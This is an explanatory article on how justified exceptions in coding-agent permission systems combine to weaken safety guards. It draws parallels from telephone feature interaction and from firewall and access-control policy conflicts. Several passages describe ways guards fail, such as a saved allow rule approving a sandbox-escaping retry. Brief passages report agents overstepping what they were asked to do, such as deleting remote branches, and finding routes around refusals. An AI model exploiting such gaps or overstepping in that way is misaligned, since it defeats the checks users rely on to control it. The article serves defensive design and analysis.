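# How justified exceptions combine to undermine safety guards in agent tool systems

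## What are guards and exceptions in an agent's tool system?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and that acts by calling tools, which let it read and edit files, run commands, fetch web pages or send messages. Some of those actions destroy data or send it to people who should not have it, so developers build guards into the program around the model. A guard is any check that can block an action or hold it for approval. Guards strict enough to stop every doubtful action would also stop most useful work, so developers and users add exceptions. An exception is a condition under which a guard does not apply, or applies more weakly. Each exception usually has a decent reason behind it, but two exceptions that are harmless separately can together let through an action that nobody meant to allow.

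Much of the public information about guards concerns coding agents, which write and change software, often on a developer's machine. The AI company Anthropic has documented in detail the guards in its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI has described the guards in its coding agent, Codex.

### How the agent loop works

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, turns that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, and Claude Code follows the same one:

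1. The harness sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments.
3. The harness checks the call against its guards. It then runs the call, refuses it or holds it for a person.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation. After a refusal, the result is a rejection message.
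5. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model calls the shell, the tool that runs typed commands, to run the tests, and three fail. It calls the file reader on the code and on the test file, calls the editor to change the code, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. This simple job takes five tool calls, and each goes through step 3 separately. Longer tasks can take hundreds.

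*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions based on building one harness and testing ten others, describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", which is the principle behind step 3. Written instructions to the model affect which calls it attempts, but not which calls the harness will run.

Step 4 matters because a refusal does not end the task. The model receives the rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A guard therefore usually has to check a series of attempts to finish the same job.

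### The main kinds of guard

The simplest guards are rules that match a tool call by its name and arguments. In Anthropic's documentation on permissions, allow rules let a matching call run without approval, ask rules send it to a person, and deny rules block it. A developer might allow the command that runs a project's tests, ask before any command that publishes code, and deny reads of the file that holds the project's passwords.

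An approval request shows the user a tool call and lets them decide whether it runs. When Claude Code needs approval to run a project's tests, it shows the command with a short description, and the user can accept once, accept and not be asked about that command again, or refuse. Claude Code also has a planning mode, in which the agent writes a plan and the user approves or rejects all of it before any editing starts.

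Automatic checkers take over some or all of that reviewing. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model, called the classifier, judges tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository) and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. The checker is designed to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. In Codex, a separate reviewer agent can answer approval requests in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval.

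A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a command can reach after rules and approvals have let it start. Under the defaults in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the operating system lets a build script write only inside the project folder, and a proxy passes network traffic only to approved domains. Codex is stricter about the network and starts with access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Neither sandbox covers everything the agent does. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, while its file editor relies on permission rules. Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails.

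The last common kind of guard is a list of protected files. These files, which include the agent's own configuration, hold settings that affect what other programs do later. Anthropic's page on permission modes lists, among others, the folder where the version-control program Git keeps a repository's state. In the ordinary modes, an agent that can freely edit a project's source code still triggers a check when it tries to write to that folder, and an allow rule in a settings file does not remove the check.

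Several of these guards may check a single command in turn. This is deliberate, since one guard can catch what another misses. It also means that people very often justify relaxing one guard by pointing to another that is still in place.

### What counts as an exception, and why people add them

An exception is a condition under which a guard is skipped or weakened. The word covers settings that go by different names, such as an allow rule, a saved "don't ask again", a command that runs outside the sandbox, or a class of action that never goes to the checker. Anthropic uses "allow exceptions" more narrowly, for benign actions that match one of the checker's block rules, such as installing a software package that the project already lists as a requirement.

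Speed is a common reason for exceptions. Each call to the checker adds a delay, so in auto mode, edits inside the project folder skip it. Anthropic also argues that these edits are reversible, because version control records changes to the project and a developer can inspect and undo them later.

Another reason for exceptions is to interrupt users less often. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder or search a file, without asking for permission. OpenAI's general principle for Codex is that low-risk everyday actions "should be frictionless" and higher-risk ones should stop for review.

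Some exceptions exist because software breaks without them. Docker, a program for running applications in isolated containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests a setting that runs Docker commands outside it. More generally, when a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may retry it without the sandbox, subject to the normal permission checks.

Trusted destinations are another kind of exception. The checker in auto mode trusts the current repository and the remote copies already configured when the session starts, and an organisation can add its own domains and storage. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that it used to think of a list of approved domains as a filter on where data could go, but now thinks of it as a grant of capability, because approving a domain gives the agent access to every function reachable there.

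### Approval fatigue

The reason with the most evidence is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve one request after another. Anthropic reports that it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. In an earlier count, users approved about 93% of requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

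Those percentages do not prove that users are careless. Most requests concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic concedes, and a fully attentive user would approve nearly all of them. A plan gives a user more to disagree with, including matters of taste unrelated to safety. The 39% does show that users are willing to say no when a question seems worth their time.

An experiment in the same publication is stronger evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their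 own at stake, so they may have approved requests more freely than a developer would at work, and Anthropic published the result while making the checker its default. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline over a session, since it stayed the same throughout, but the testers who clicked through fifty requests may have been less careful to begin with.

If approval fatigue is real, an exception for harmless actions can improve safety by saving the user's attention for the requests that matter. Anthropic says its sandbox, which lets most commands run without approval, cut permission requests by 84%. Joshi also sees noisy rules as a drawback because they train people to click yes.

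Fatigue also shapes the exceptions that users write for themselves. The option to stop approval requests appears in the request itself, when the user is already tired of them. Joshi lists the grants a harness can offer at that point. A grant for the exact command is safest but leads to more requests later. A broader grant can cover every command that begins the same way, or anything the tool can do. Broader grants lead to fewer requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand.

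### Justified one at a time

Most of these exceptions have a local justification, meaning an argument that the exception is safe as long as the rest of the system stays the same. For example, edits may skip the checker because a person can review them later, and commands may run without approval because the sandbox contains them. Such arguments can be correct, but each one depends on the other guards staying in place.

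An imaginary accounts office requires two signatures on every payment. The manager makes an exception for regular suppliers, whose invoices need only one signature because somebody vetted those suppliers when they joined the list. Later, a different manager lets any clerk add names to the list without a second signature, because adding a name moves no money. Both arguments are reasonable, but together the exceptions let a single clerk add anyone to the list and then pay them. Neither manager approved that, and neither would find it by rereading their own decision.

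Claude Code's documentation describes a real case with the same structure. Commands in the sandbox can run without approval because the sandbox limits what they can do. A command that fails there may be retried outside the sandbox, which is acceptable because it must then pass the permission checks. But the user may have saved an allow rule for that command, perhaps only to avoid tedious prompts, and by default that rule can approve the retry without a prompt. Allowing a familiar command is reasonable, but the rule also removes the approval that made the retry acceptable. Anthropic provides a strict mode that turns the retry off.

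More careful review would help only up to a point, because different people add the exceptions. The vendor ships some as defaults, an administrator sets others for the organisation, a colleague may have put a few in the project's shared settings, and the developer adds more with a click. Claude Code merges the sandbox's lists of permitted paths from all these levels into one configuration. Each person judges an exception against the system as they know it, but the agent acts under the merged result, and a later addition can undermine reasoning that was sound at the time.

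The failure also does not require an attacker. An agent that meets a refusal will usually look for another way to do its job, and the guards may permit every step it then takes. Anthropic observes that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but is also more resourceful in reaching its goal, and often finds a route that avoids "restrictions nobody thought to write down".

### Coding errors and rules that are too broad

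Guards also fail in simpler ways, such as through a coding error in a single guard. Before version 2.1.235 of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file-edit request could approve the action for the rest of the session instead of closing the comment box. The designers fixed this without changing any exceptions.

A single permission can also be too broad. An allow rule for every command that starts with `git log` lets the agent read a project's history, but a rule for every command that starts with `git` also lets it delete or publish work. In that case the guard applies the rule correctly and the rule itself is the mistake, which someone can see by reading that one line. Anthropic can therefore identify many overbroad rules in advance. Auto mode sets aside those it recognises as letting an agent run arbitrary code, though the company admits that any such list will be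 incomplete.

When exceptions combine to open a gap, each guard works as designed and each rule may look suitably narrow. The fix is one way to distinguish this case from others. A coding error needs new code, and an overbroad rule needs narrowing. In the accounts office, withdrawing either exception closes the gap, so it makes little sense to ask which one was faulty. Telephone engineers met the same problem long before agents existed and called it feature interaction, in which one feature changes how another behaves when both are present.

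## What did telephone engineers learn about features that fail only in combination?

In the 1960s, computers began to control telephone switches, the machines that connect one line to another. Wiring determines how a relay switch connects calls, but a computer-controlled switch runs a program, so engineers can add abilities by adding code. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, written at AT&T, traces telephone features to this change and defines a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. Call forwarding and voice mail are examples. Customers subscribe to the features they need and can turn many of them on and off.

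Zave writes a system built this way as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on. B is the base, which in telephony is the plain service that connects two telephones. Each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever operation combines them. Unlike adding a number to a sum, adding F2 to B + F1 can change what F1 does, even though nobody has edited F1 and neither feature's description mentions the change.

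Engineers had to work out how each new feature would affect the existing ones. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Labs, calls this a "significant task" and describes doing it feature by feature. For example, Automatic Callback rings a caller back when a busy line becomes free, while Call Waiting lets a second call through to a busy line. The engineers needed a rule that a caller can use Automatic Callback on a line with Call Waiting only if somebody is already waiting there. By 2002, according to Bredereke's *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, switches had hundreds of features, and even one hundred features make 4,950 pairs.

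### Three phone calls

Originating call screening stops a line from calling the numbers on a list. Forwarding on busy sends a call elsewhere when the line is in use. *Feature Interaction*, a review of the field's first decade by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), gives an example in which user A's screening list includes C, and user B forwards calls to C when busy.

1. A dials B.
2. The switch looks for B's number on A's list, does not find it and lets the call proceed.
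3. B's line is busy, so B's forwarding sends the call to C.
4. A and C are connected, which A's screening was there to prevent.

The check in step 2 was correct for the number A dialled. In the basic service, a call always reaches the number dialled, so checking that number also checks the line reached. Forwarding sends the call to a different line. According to Bredereke, forwarding changes what "the called user" means, but screening still uses the old meaning.

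An obvious repair, applying forwarding first and screening the final destination, also fails in a case Bredereke gives. A user blocks long-distance calls from a line and later forwards its incoming calls to a friend's house in a neighbouring town. The switch screens the forwarded part of each call as if it were an ordinary long-distance call and blocks it, so nobody who calls the user gets through. Changing the order replaces one failure with another because the two features still have no common definition of who is calling whom.

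Do Not Disturb can fail in a simpler way, when a call arrives by a route that has no check on it. In a case from Zave, Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, the switch forwards the call and Carol's phone rings, because Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls.

Zave's example of call blocking uses the same three people. Carol blocks all calls from Alice, and Bob again forwards his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature sends the call to Carol and replaces Alice's address with Bob's as the source, because Bob is responsible for this part of the call. Carol's blocking feature checks the source address, which is now Bob's, and lets the phone ring.

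Replacing the address is justified locally, as many exceptions in agent systems are. It does no harm as long as no later feature uses the address to identify the caller. But Call Blocking and Call Return, which rings back the last caller, both use it that way. If Carol misses the forwarded call and tries to return it, her phone calls Bob, whose forwarding sends the call back to her.

### The formal definition

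Researchers who model telephone systems mathematically need a stricter test than "one feature changes another". In the version set out by Calder and colleagues, each feature comes with a property, a statement of what the feature should guarantee. Let φ1 be the property for F1 and φ2 the property for F2, and read ⊨ as "satisfies". The two features interact when:

- B + F1 ⊨ φ1
- B + F2 ⊨ φ2
- B + F1 + F2 does not satisfy φ1 and φ2 together.

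Developers who test each feature on its own check only the first two lines, and a system can satisfy both and still fail the third.

For the screening example, let φ1 be "A is never connected to C" and φ2 be "when B is busy, calls to B go to C". Each holds when its feature is the only one present. If both features are present and A calls B while B is busy, the switch violates φ1 by connecting A to C or φ2 by not connecting them. No program could satisfy both properties as written, so somebody has to decide which to weaken. The call-blocking example is easier to repair, because forwarding could deliver the call to Carol's line and blocking could keep her phone silent, provided the call still carried Alice's address.

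How well the definition works depends on the properties. If φ1 required only that A cannot dial C, the combined system would satisfy it, and a tool that checked φ1 would report no violation. The person writing the property has to state the purpose of the screening, which is often harder than stating what it does.

Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, keep the broader definition, under which any change in a feature's behaviour is an interaction. Most features therefore interact with something, because their purpose is to change existing behaviour. The definition catches changes that nobody wrote a property about, but also every change that the designers intended.

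According to Calder and colleagues, the formal work showed that adding features is "non-monotonic", meaning that a conclusion about the smaller system may stop being true when the system grows. A proof that B + F1 satisfies φ1 therefore doesn't guarantee that B + F1 + F2 does. Likewise, a local justification for one exception may no longer hold once another exception is added.

### Where interactions come from

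Zave lists eight common causes:

- Some features create "particular exceptions to more general features".
- People on the same call have conflicting goals and use their features to pursue them.
- Several features offer different treatments for the same condition, such as a busy line.
- One feature fills a role that another feature refers to.
- People use a protocol designed for two parties to connect more than two.
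- A feature depends on an assumption about technology, and the technology changes. A Call Waiting feature that interrupts every channel of the held call makes sense for voice, but it also freezes the picture on a video call.
- Features compete for a shared resource, such as the voice channel to a user.
- One signal has several meanings. A traveller who makes a credit-card call to a voice-mail service may press # to give the service a command, and the credit-card feature may take it as a request to end the call.

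The first cause on the list matters most for guards. "Exception" here means any special case of general behaviour, which is broader than its meaning in an agent's permission settings. In the basic telephone service, dialling a number rings that phone. Forwarding, screening, Do Not Disturb and Call Blocking are all exceptions to this rule. A designer can write each of them correctly against the general rule without considering the others. In an agent system, a guard is already an exception to the general rule that the harness runs what the model requests, so an allow rule that skips the guard is an exception to an exception.

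A different classification comes from Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*. Most of the team worked at Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone companies, and "IN" stands for the Intelligent Network, a standard way of adding services to switches. Their benchmark is a set of 22 examples for judging how much of the problem a proposed method covers. It sorts them by how many users and network components take part, as Au and Atlee describe:

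| Who and what takes part | Number of examples | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one component | 5 | Three-way calling and the 911 emergency service |
| One user, several components | 3 | Credit-card calling and voice mail |
| Several users, one component | 2 | Screening and forwarding on the same line |
| Several users, several components | 8 | Screening and forwarding on different lines |
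| Customer features and system features | 4 | Hotel billing that guesses from elapsed time whether a call connected |

In the emergency example, a protective rule hinders someone who needs help. A subscriber sets up a three-way call by putting one person on hold and dialing another, but the 911 feature stops callers from putting the emergency operator on hold. Someone who calls a distressed friend and then 911 can connect all three, but someone who calls 911 first cannot add the friend. An exception to the no-hold rule would be a natural fix, but engineers would then have to check it against every other feature.

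The benchmark also sorts its examples by cause, because problems with the same cause may have the same solution. Bredereke gives the main categories as violated assumptions, limits on what the network supports, and problems inherent in distributed systems. Screening defeated by forwarding fits the first category. Network limits caused ambiguity on old telephones, which could send so few signals that a brief press of the hook could mean either "add a third person" or "answer the waiting call". Distributed systems can also fail through timing alone. Two phones that automatically return calls may ring each other at the same moment, find each other busy, and do the same on the next attempt.

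Au and Atlee tested their detection tools on the benchmark, which they counted as 23 interactions because they split one example in two. The tools found 11. They were good at detecting when one feature changed another's data or course of action, when two features needed the same resource, or when part of a feature could no longer run. Detecting four more required an unfinished component that would check each feature's stated assumptions. Those four included both screening-and-forwarding examples, which the tools could find only if given the assumption that screening has approved everyone connected to A. A general search for altered behaviour doesn't need stated assumptions, but it may miss a guard that was defeated even though it ran exactly as programmed.

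Users have trouble with combinations too. Bredereke (2003), in *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, found that 8 of the 22 examples could leave a user wrong about the telephone system's state, most commonly because the user did not know how the features worked together. This finding comes from one researcher's reading of written examples, without tests on users, but it gives some reason to doubt that a customer who turns on two features knows what they will do together.

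### What the field tried

A series of international workshops began in 1992. The next year, in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993) divided the available methods into avoiding, detecting and resolving interactions, and judged them all partial solutions. By 2002, Calder and colleagues could sort a decade of research into software engineering, formal methods and on-line techniques.

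The software engineers tried to catch interactions while a service was still in development. Some designed architectures that allow only safe arrangements of features. Zave helped develop one of these, Distributed Feature Composition. Other engineers added steps to the development process. One European project set out a procedure that filters the possible interactions, looks for real ones among those left, and then works out a solution for each.

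Filtering is a quick first pass that discards unlikely combinations, so that engineers do the slow, laborious analysis only on the rest. Calder and colleagues found little agreement between research teams overall, but many teams favoured filtering, and it was widely accepted that automated methods were suitable only for directing a thorough analysis by hand. If a filter wrongly discards a combination that causes a problem, the later analysis will miss it.

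Researchers in formal methods described features as logical properties, state machines, or both, and then looked for contradictions. Many used automated tools, including model checkers, which search a system's possible states for violations. The main difficulty was the number of states. Au and Atlee's model of a group of calls had 200 transitions between states with three-way calling alone, 1,000 with Call Waiting alone, and more than 5,000 with three-way calling on one user's line and Call Waiting on another's.

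On-line techniques handle interactions during calls, using either a program that supervises the features or negotiation between the features. They can cope with features that nobody knew about at design time, but they must act at once and with little information. Many simply ended the call. Calder and colleagues ask whether that is so bad, since one call costs little and a cleverer resolution might still confuse the people on the line.

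They are less forgiving about the evidence. They could cite only five software-engineering papers that reported industrial-scale studies, and the papers proposing whole development processes reported no experiments. Most formal studies had tested their methods on interactions that researchers already knew about, which shows that a method can find a problem but gives little indication of how many it would miss. There was no conclusive study of on-line techniques in industrial use. The pessimistic answer, they write, is that "we have failed thus far".

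They then reject that answer as too simple. The formal work had greatly improved understanding of the problem, and some methods had found unexpected interactions in two public contests. The first contest, according to *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000), required teams to use automated tools on the requirements for new features. Telephone companies were also reluctant to discuss their methods, so some of the research may have been in use without outsiders knowing, though secrecy could equally have hidden methods that failed. The published record is much stronger evidence that the problem is real and hard than that any particular method solves it.

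### When an interaction is wanted

Zave objects strongly to treating interactions as faults, as most of this research did, because some are useful and some are the whole reason for a design. Suppose a customer has one feature that sends callers to voice mail when the line is busy and another that forwards them to a colleague. The switch gives forwarding the higher priority and runs only the highest-priority feature that is turned on. Voice mail then doesn't answer when the line is busy, although its own description calls for it to. The designers intended this interaction, which lets them add a new way of handling busy lines without rewriting the old ones. Without the priority rule, they would have to add "unless forwarding is on" to the voice-mail feature's conditions.

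Replacing a call's source address defeated Carol's call blocking, but it is useful elsewhere. In another of Zave's examples, a doctor calls patients from home, and a feature shows them the practice's address instead of the doctor's home number. This gives the doctor some privacy, and patients who call back reach the doctor wherever the doctor is. A ban on changing source addresses would stop both the call that got through to Carol and the doctor's feature.

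The same call-forwarding settings can be right in one situation and wrong in another. If Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Carol, whether a call to Alice should go on to Carol depends on why they set up forwarding. If Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is temporarily working at Carol's phone, the call should go there so that Bob can answer it. But if Bob is on holiday and Alice is using his office, the call should stop at Bob's phone, where Alice is, instead of going on to Carol, who is Bob's secretary. The switch has the same settings in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Zave concludes that the boundary between good and bad interactions is often subjective and depends on which behaviour people want.

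This makes it harder to search an agent's settings for dangerous combinations. Every exception to a guard is a wanted interaction, since somebody added it to change what the guard does. If a search reported every setting that changes another, the dangerous combinations would be hard to find among the intended ones. Zave does count an interaction as bad if it violates a well-established global principle, but adds that telephony has few such principles. A development team may have more, such as a rule that the project's passwords must never leave the machine.

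### Beyond the telephone

Zave rejected some people's hope that moving calls onto the internet would end the problem, and expected internet technology to ease only one of the eight causes, the signals with several meanings. Lennox and Schulzrinne (2000), in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, agreed that richer signals would help but foresaw new problems. Features would run on equipment belonging to separate organisations, which might compete or not know of each other. Customers would also be able to program features themselves, as users of coding agents now write their own allow rules, and these "amateur feature designers" might not think about interactions at all.

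The problem also appeared outside telephony. Calder and colleagues mention a car that unlocks its doors after a collision so that passengers can escape. A thief can trigger the same response by hitting the front of the parked car. The safety feature treats every collision as an accident, so it unlocks doors that the security feature is meant to keep locked.

An e-mail example is closer to the guards on an agent. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2013) retells a case in which one computer sends an encrypted message to a second, which automatically forwards its mail to a third. If the second computer doesn't have the third one's public key, it can't encrypt the message again, so it forwards it as plain text. Encryption and forwarding each work alone, but together they send a secret across the network in readable form, even though nobody is trying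 to steal it.

Apel and colleagues classify interactions by order and visibility so that they can compare them across different kinds of software. The order is the smallest number of features needed to produce the interaction, minus one, so an interaction that needs three features has order two. If the failure still happens without a feature, that feature is not part of the interaction. Visibility describes whether an interaction shows in the program's behaviour, such as a crash or a slowdown, or only inside the program, such as extra code that makes two features work together.

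Higher-order interactions are harder to search for, because 20 features form only 190 pairs but more than a million combinations of two or more. Researchers had often checked only pairs, assuming that most interactions involve two features. Apel and colleagues tested that assumption with preliminary data from four widely used programs and found interactions of order two or higher in all of them. Orders reached 33 in the Linux kernel, which has 9,102 features, but most interactions in the four programs had orders below 10.

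The Linux figure is less alarming than it looks. It comes from the structure of the source code, where dozens of settings can determine whether a block is included, and such a block need not contain a fault. The data for GCC, a program that translates source code into a form computers can run, came from actual faults that appeared only under certain combinations of settings. Interactions that showed in a program's behaviour were much rarer than internal ones, and few had high orders. Because each program supplied data on a different kind of interaction, these differences may reflect the programs rather than the kinds of interaction. All four programs were mature, and Apel and colleagues warn that developers may already have removed many interactions present in earlier versions.

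## Which rule wins when an exception and a prohibition both apply?

Many feature interactions stay hidden until someone makes a call that triggers them. An interaction is easier to see when a prohibition and an exception match the same request. Suppose a developer's agent can use `aws`, a command-line program that controls an Amazon cloud account. One line in the agent's settings denies every `aws` command, and another allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. When the agent tries to list the files, both lines match, but the harness can follow only one.

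When an exception allows a request that a prohibition forbids, access control researchers call it a policy conflict. Any system that permits such conflicts needs a combining rule, a procedure for reaching one decision when several rules apply. Agent tools use different combining rules, so the same exception and prohibition can let a command run in one tool and block it in another.

### Why anyone writes rules that disagree

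Some early work on policy conflict came from managing large computer networks, where several managers write rules independently. Moffett and Sloman (1994), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, distinguish policies that prompt someone to act from policies that give or withhold the authority to act. An action needs both a policy that prompts it and the authority to carry it out. In one of their examples, a college's network manager has a duty to report on some machines in a public network but no authority to query them, while the public network's manager has the authority but no duty to report.

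In their model, a reference monitor intercepts every attempted action and allows it only if the authority policies permit it. An agent's harness sits in the same position between the language model and its tools.

Positive policies permit or require actions, and negative policies forbid or deter them. One rule can therefore permit what another forbids, and a manager can have a duty to do something that a rule forbids. Agents face both conflicts. For example, if a user tells an agent to publish a release in a project whose settings deny publishing, the agent has a duty to publish but no authority to do so.

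A system that has only permissions and refuses everything else avoids contradictions between permissions and prohibitions, but it makes exceptions laborious to write. To open a folder to a department of fifty people except one contractor, an administrator would have to list the other forty-nine. If the system also accepts prohibitions, the administrator needs only two rules, one permitting the department and one forbidding the contractor, which intentionally contradict each other about the contractor.

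*Flexible Support for Multiple Access Control Policies* (Jajodia, Samarati and colleagues, 2001) presents a framework for systems with both positive and negative authorisations. Each organisation's administrator chooses whether denials or permissions take precedence, how a rule about a group passes down to its members, and what happens when no rule applies. Lupu and Sloman (1999), in *Conflicts in policy-based distributed systems management*, accept that some conflicts are deliberate, since a system may need exceptions to its normal authorisation policies, and discuss forms of precedence that let inconsistent policies coexist.

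### Four ways for two firewall rules to overlap

A firewall checks network traffic against an ordered list of rules and follows the first one that matches, so a correct rule in the wrong place can have no effect. *Discovery of Policy Anomalies in Distributed Firewalls* (Al-Shaer and Hamed, 2004) classifies the anomalies that can occur between two rules. In the following examples of four of these anomalies, the accounts computer is on the office network.

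| Anomaly | First rule | Second rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Deny the office network access to the database | Allow the accounts computer to reach the database | The second rule never takes effect |
| Generalisation | Allow the accounts computer to reach the database | Deny the office network access to the database | The accounts computer gets through and the rest of the office does not |
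| Correlation | Allow the accounts computer to reach any server | Deny the office network access to the database | The accounts computer reaches the database, but swapping the rules would block it |
| Redundancy | Deny the office network access to the database | Deny the accounts computer access to the database | Removing the second rule changes nothing |

Shadowing and generalisation involve the same two rules in opposite orders. Al-Shaer and Hamed treat shadowing as an error, because the author of a rule presumably wanted it to do something. They only warn about generalisation, since administrators often put a narrow exception before a broad rule on purpose. In correlation, each rule covers some traffic that the other doesn't, so nobody can tell from the rules alone which one is the exception.

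A redundant rule does no harm by itself, but its redundancy can seem to justify deleting a rule that will be needed later. Suppose an administrator deletes the rule blocking the accounts computer from the database because a broader rule already covers it. If someone later removes the broader rule to let the sales team in, the accounts computer can reach the database too.

### Five combining rules

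First match is only one way to settle a conflict. The main combining rules are:

- **Deny overrides.** If any matching rule denies the request, the system refuses it.
- **Permit overrides.** If any matching rule allows the request, the system runs it.
- **First match.** The system follows the earliest matching rule in the list.
- **Last match.** The system follows the latest matching rule in the list.
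- **Most specific wins.** The system follows the matching rule with the narrowest scope.

The next table applies all five to the developer's two rules (the broad deny on `aws` commands and the narrow allow for `aws s3 ls`) when the agent tries to list the files.

| Combining rule | Deny written first | Allow written first |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Refused | Refused |
| Permit overrides | Runs | Runs |
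| First match | Refused | Runs |
| Last match | Runs | Refused |
| Most specific wins | Runs | Runs |

All five refuse `aws s3 rm`, which deletes stored files, because only the deny rule matches it.

Permit overrides and most specific wins give the same results here, but they differ when the permission is broader than the prohibition. Suppose the developer allows every `git` command and denies `git push`, which publishes work. Under most specific wins or deny overrides, the tool refuses the push. Under permit overrides, the tool runs it, so nobody can prohibit part of what a broad permission allows. That is a serious defect in a guard, and none of the agent tools compared below uses permit overrides as its general rule.

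Letting the most specific rule win is probably closest to how people read rules, since they take the narrower statement as the exception. But this doesn't resolve conflicts between correlated rules, whose scopes overlap without either containing the other. For example, if one rule denies reading anything in a `secrets` folder and another allows reading any file that ends in `.txt`, both match a text file in that folder. The system needs a second combining rule to break the tie.

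With first match and last match, an author can express any exception by putting the rules in the right order, but nobody can tell what a rule does without reading its neighbours. This matters less when the list is short and fixed. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses first match with such a list for agents. A language model answers five multiple-choice questions about each tool call, such as whether its arguments follow from the user's request, and an ordered list of rules turns the answers into a decision. The questions allow only 96 combinations of answers, so a person could write out the decision for every one. A developer can't do that for a list of shell patterns, because the number of possible commands is unlimited.

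Besides allowing or denying a request, agent tools can ask the user. Most extend deny-overrides to cover this third answer by ranking the answers from strict to lenient and taking the strictest that applies. The system also needs a default for requests that match no rule.

### What current agent tools do

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. Anthropic says specificity doesn't change this order, so the deny rule for `aws` commands also blocks the listing command. A broad ask rule also overrides a narrow allow rule. The order applies across all settings files, so if one level denies a tool, no other level can allow it. Anthropic says deny rules still apply in the mode that skips approval requests, while allow rules have no effect there.

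Users can install add-ons called "mods", which can approve or refuse tool calls and can override this order. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no settings managed by an organisation and the user hasn't signed in with a Team or Enterprise account. A developer who relies on deny rules therefore also relies on every mod that handles permissions.

In Codex, the strictest matching rule wins. OpenAI's *Rules* lists the possible results from strictest to most lenient as forbidden, prompt and allow, and marks the feature as experimental. These rules govern commands that run outside the sandbox, so an allow rule removes both the sandbox and the approval request. Codex also splits a simple chain of commands into its parts, checks each one, and applies the strictest result to the whole chain. An allow rule for a harmless command therefore can't approve a destructive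 command on the same line.

In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, developers can set a rule to `true` or `false` for each terminal command. A `false` rule overrides both a `true` rule and any approval the user gave earlier in the session. But `false` only makes the command require approval, so the user can still let it run. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, in sessions that use the company's Copilot harness, the runtime can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks these rules. The user then sees no approval request, even if a `false` rule matches.

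Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, uses numbers. The matching rule with the highest priority wins, whether it allows, denies or asks. An author gives each rule a priority from 0 to 999, and the program adds a base number for the rule's tier:

final priority = tier base + (priority ÷ 1000)

The base is 1 for built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 3 for the project (a tier that doesn't currently work), 4 for the user and 5 for an administrator. A user's rule at priority 100 comes to 4.100 and an administrator's rule at priority 20 comes to 5.020, so the administrator's rule wins. Google's *Policy engine* still uses older base numbers in its worked examples, which put these two rules at 3.100 and 4.020, but the order is the same.

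Tiers deal with the problem that people who pick priority numbers independently have no common scale. They also let an administrator's allow rule beat a user's deny rule, because only the number counts. In Claude Code, the user's deny rule would win.

OpenCode, another coding agent, follows the last matching rule. A designer might like this because each exception comes after the rule it modifies, so a person can read the policy from top to bottom. In OpenCode's built-in policy, the first line allows everything. Later lines require the agent to ask before reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords, and the final line allows files that end in `.env.example`, which normally hold only sample values.

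Letting the last matching rule win becomes risky when rules come from several places. OpenCode adds an agent's own rules after the global ones, so a broad allow rule for that agent can cancel a global deny. OpenCode's *Permissions* describes two limits on this. An approval that a user saves from a prompt never overrides a configured deny. Organisations can also write separate policies, which can only refuse requests and which OpenCode applies after all rules and saved approvals.

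Amazon's cloud company, AWS, checks agents' tool calls with Cedar, a language it developed for writing authorisation policies. Its AgentCore service puts a gateway between an agent and its remote tools, and the gateway evaluates each request before allowing it. This policy feature was released in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a request is refused if any forbid policy matches it, even if a permit policy also matches. If no forbid policy matches, the request is approved when a permit policy matches and refused otherwise.

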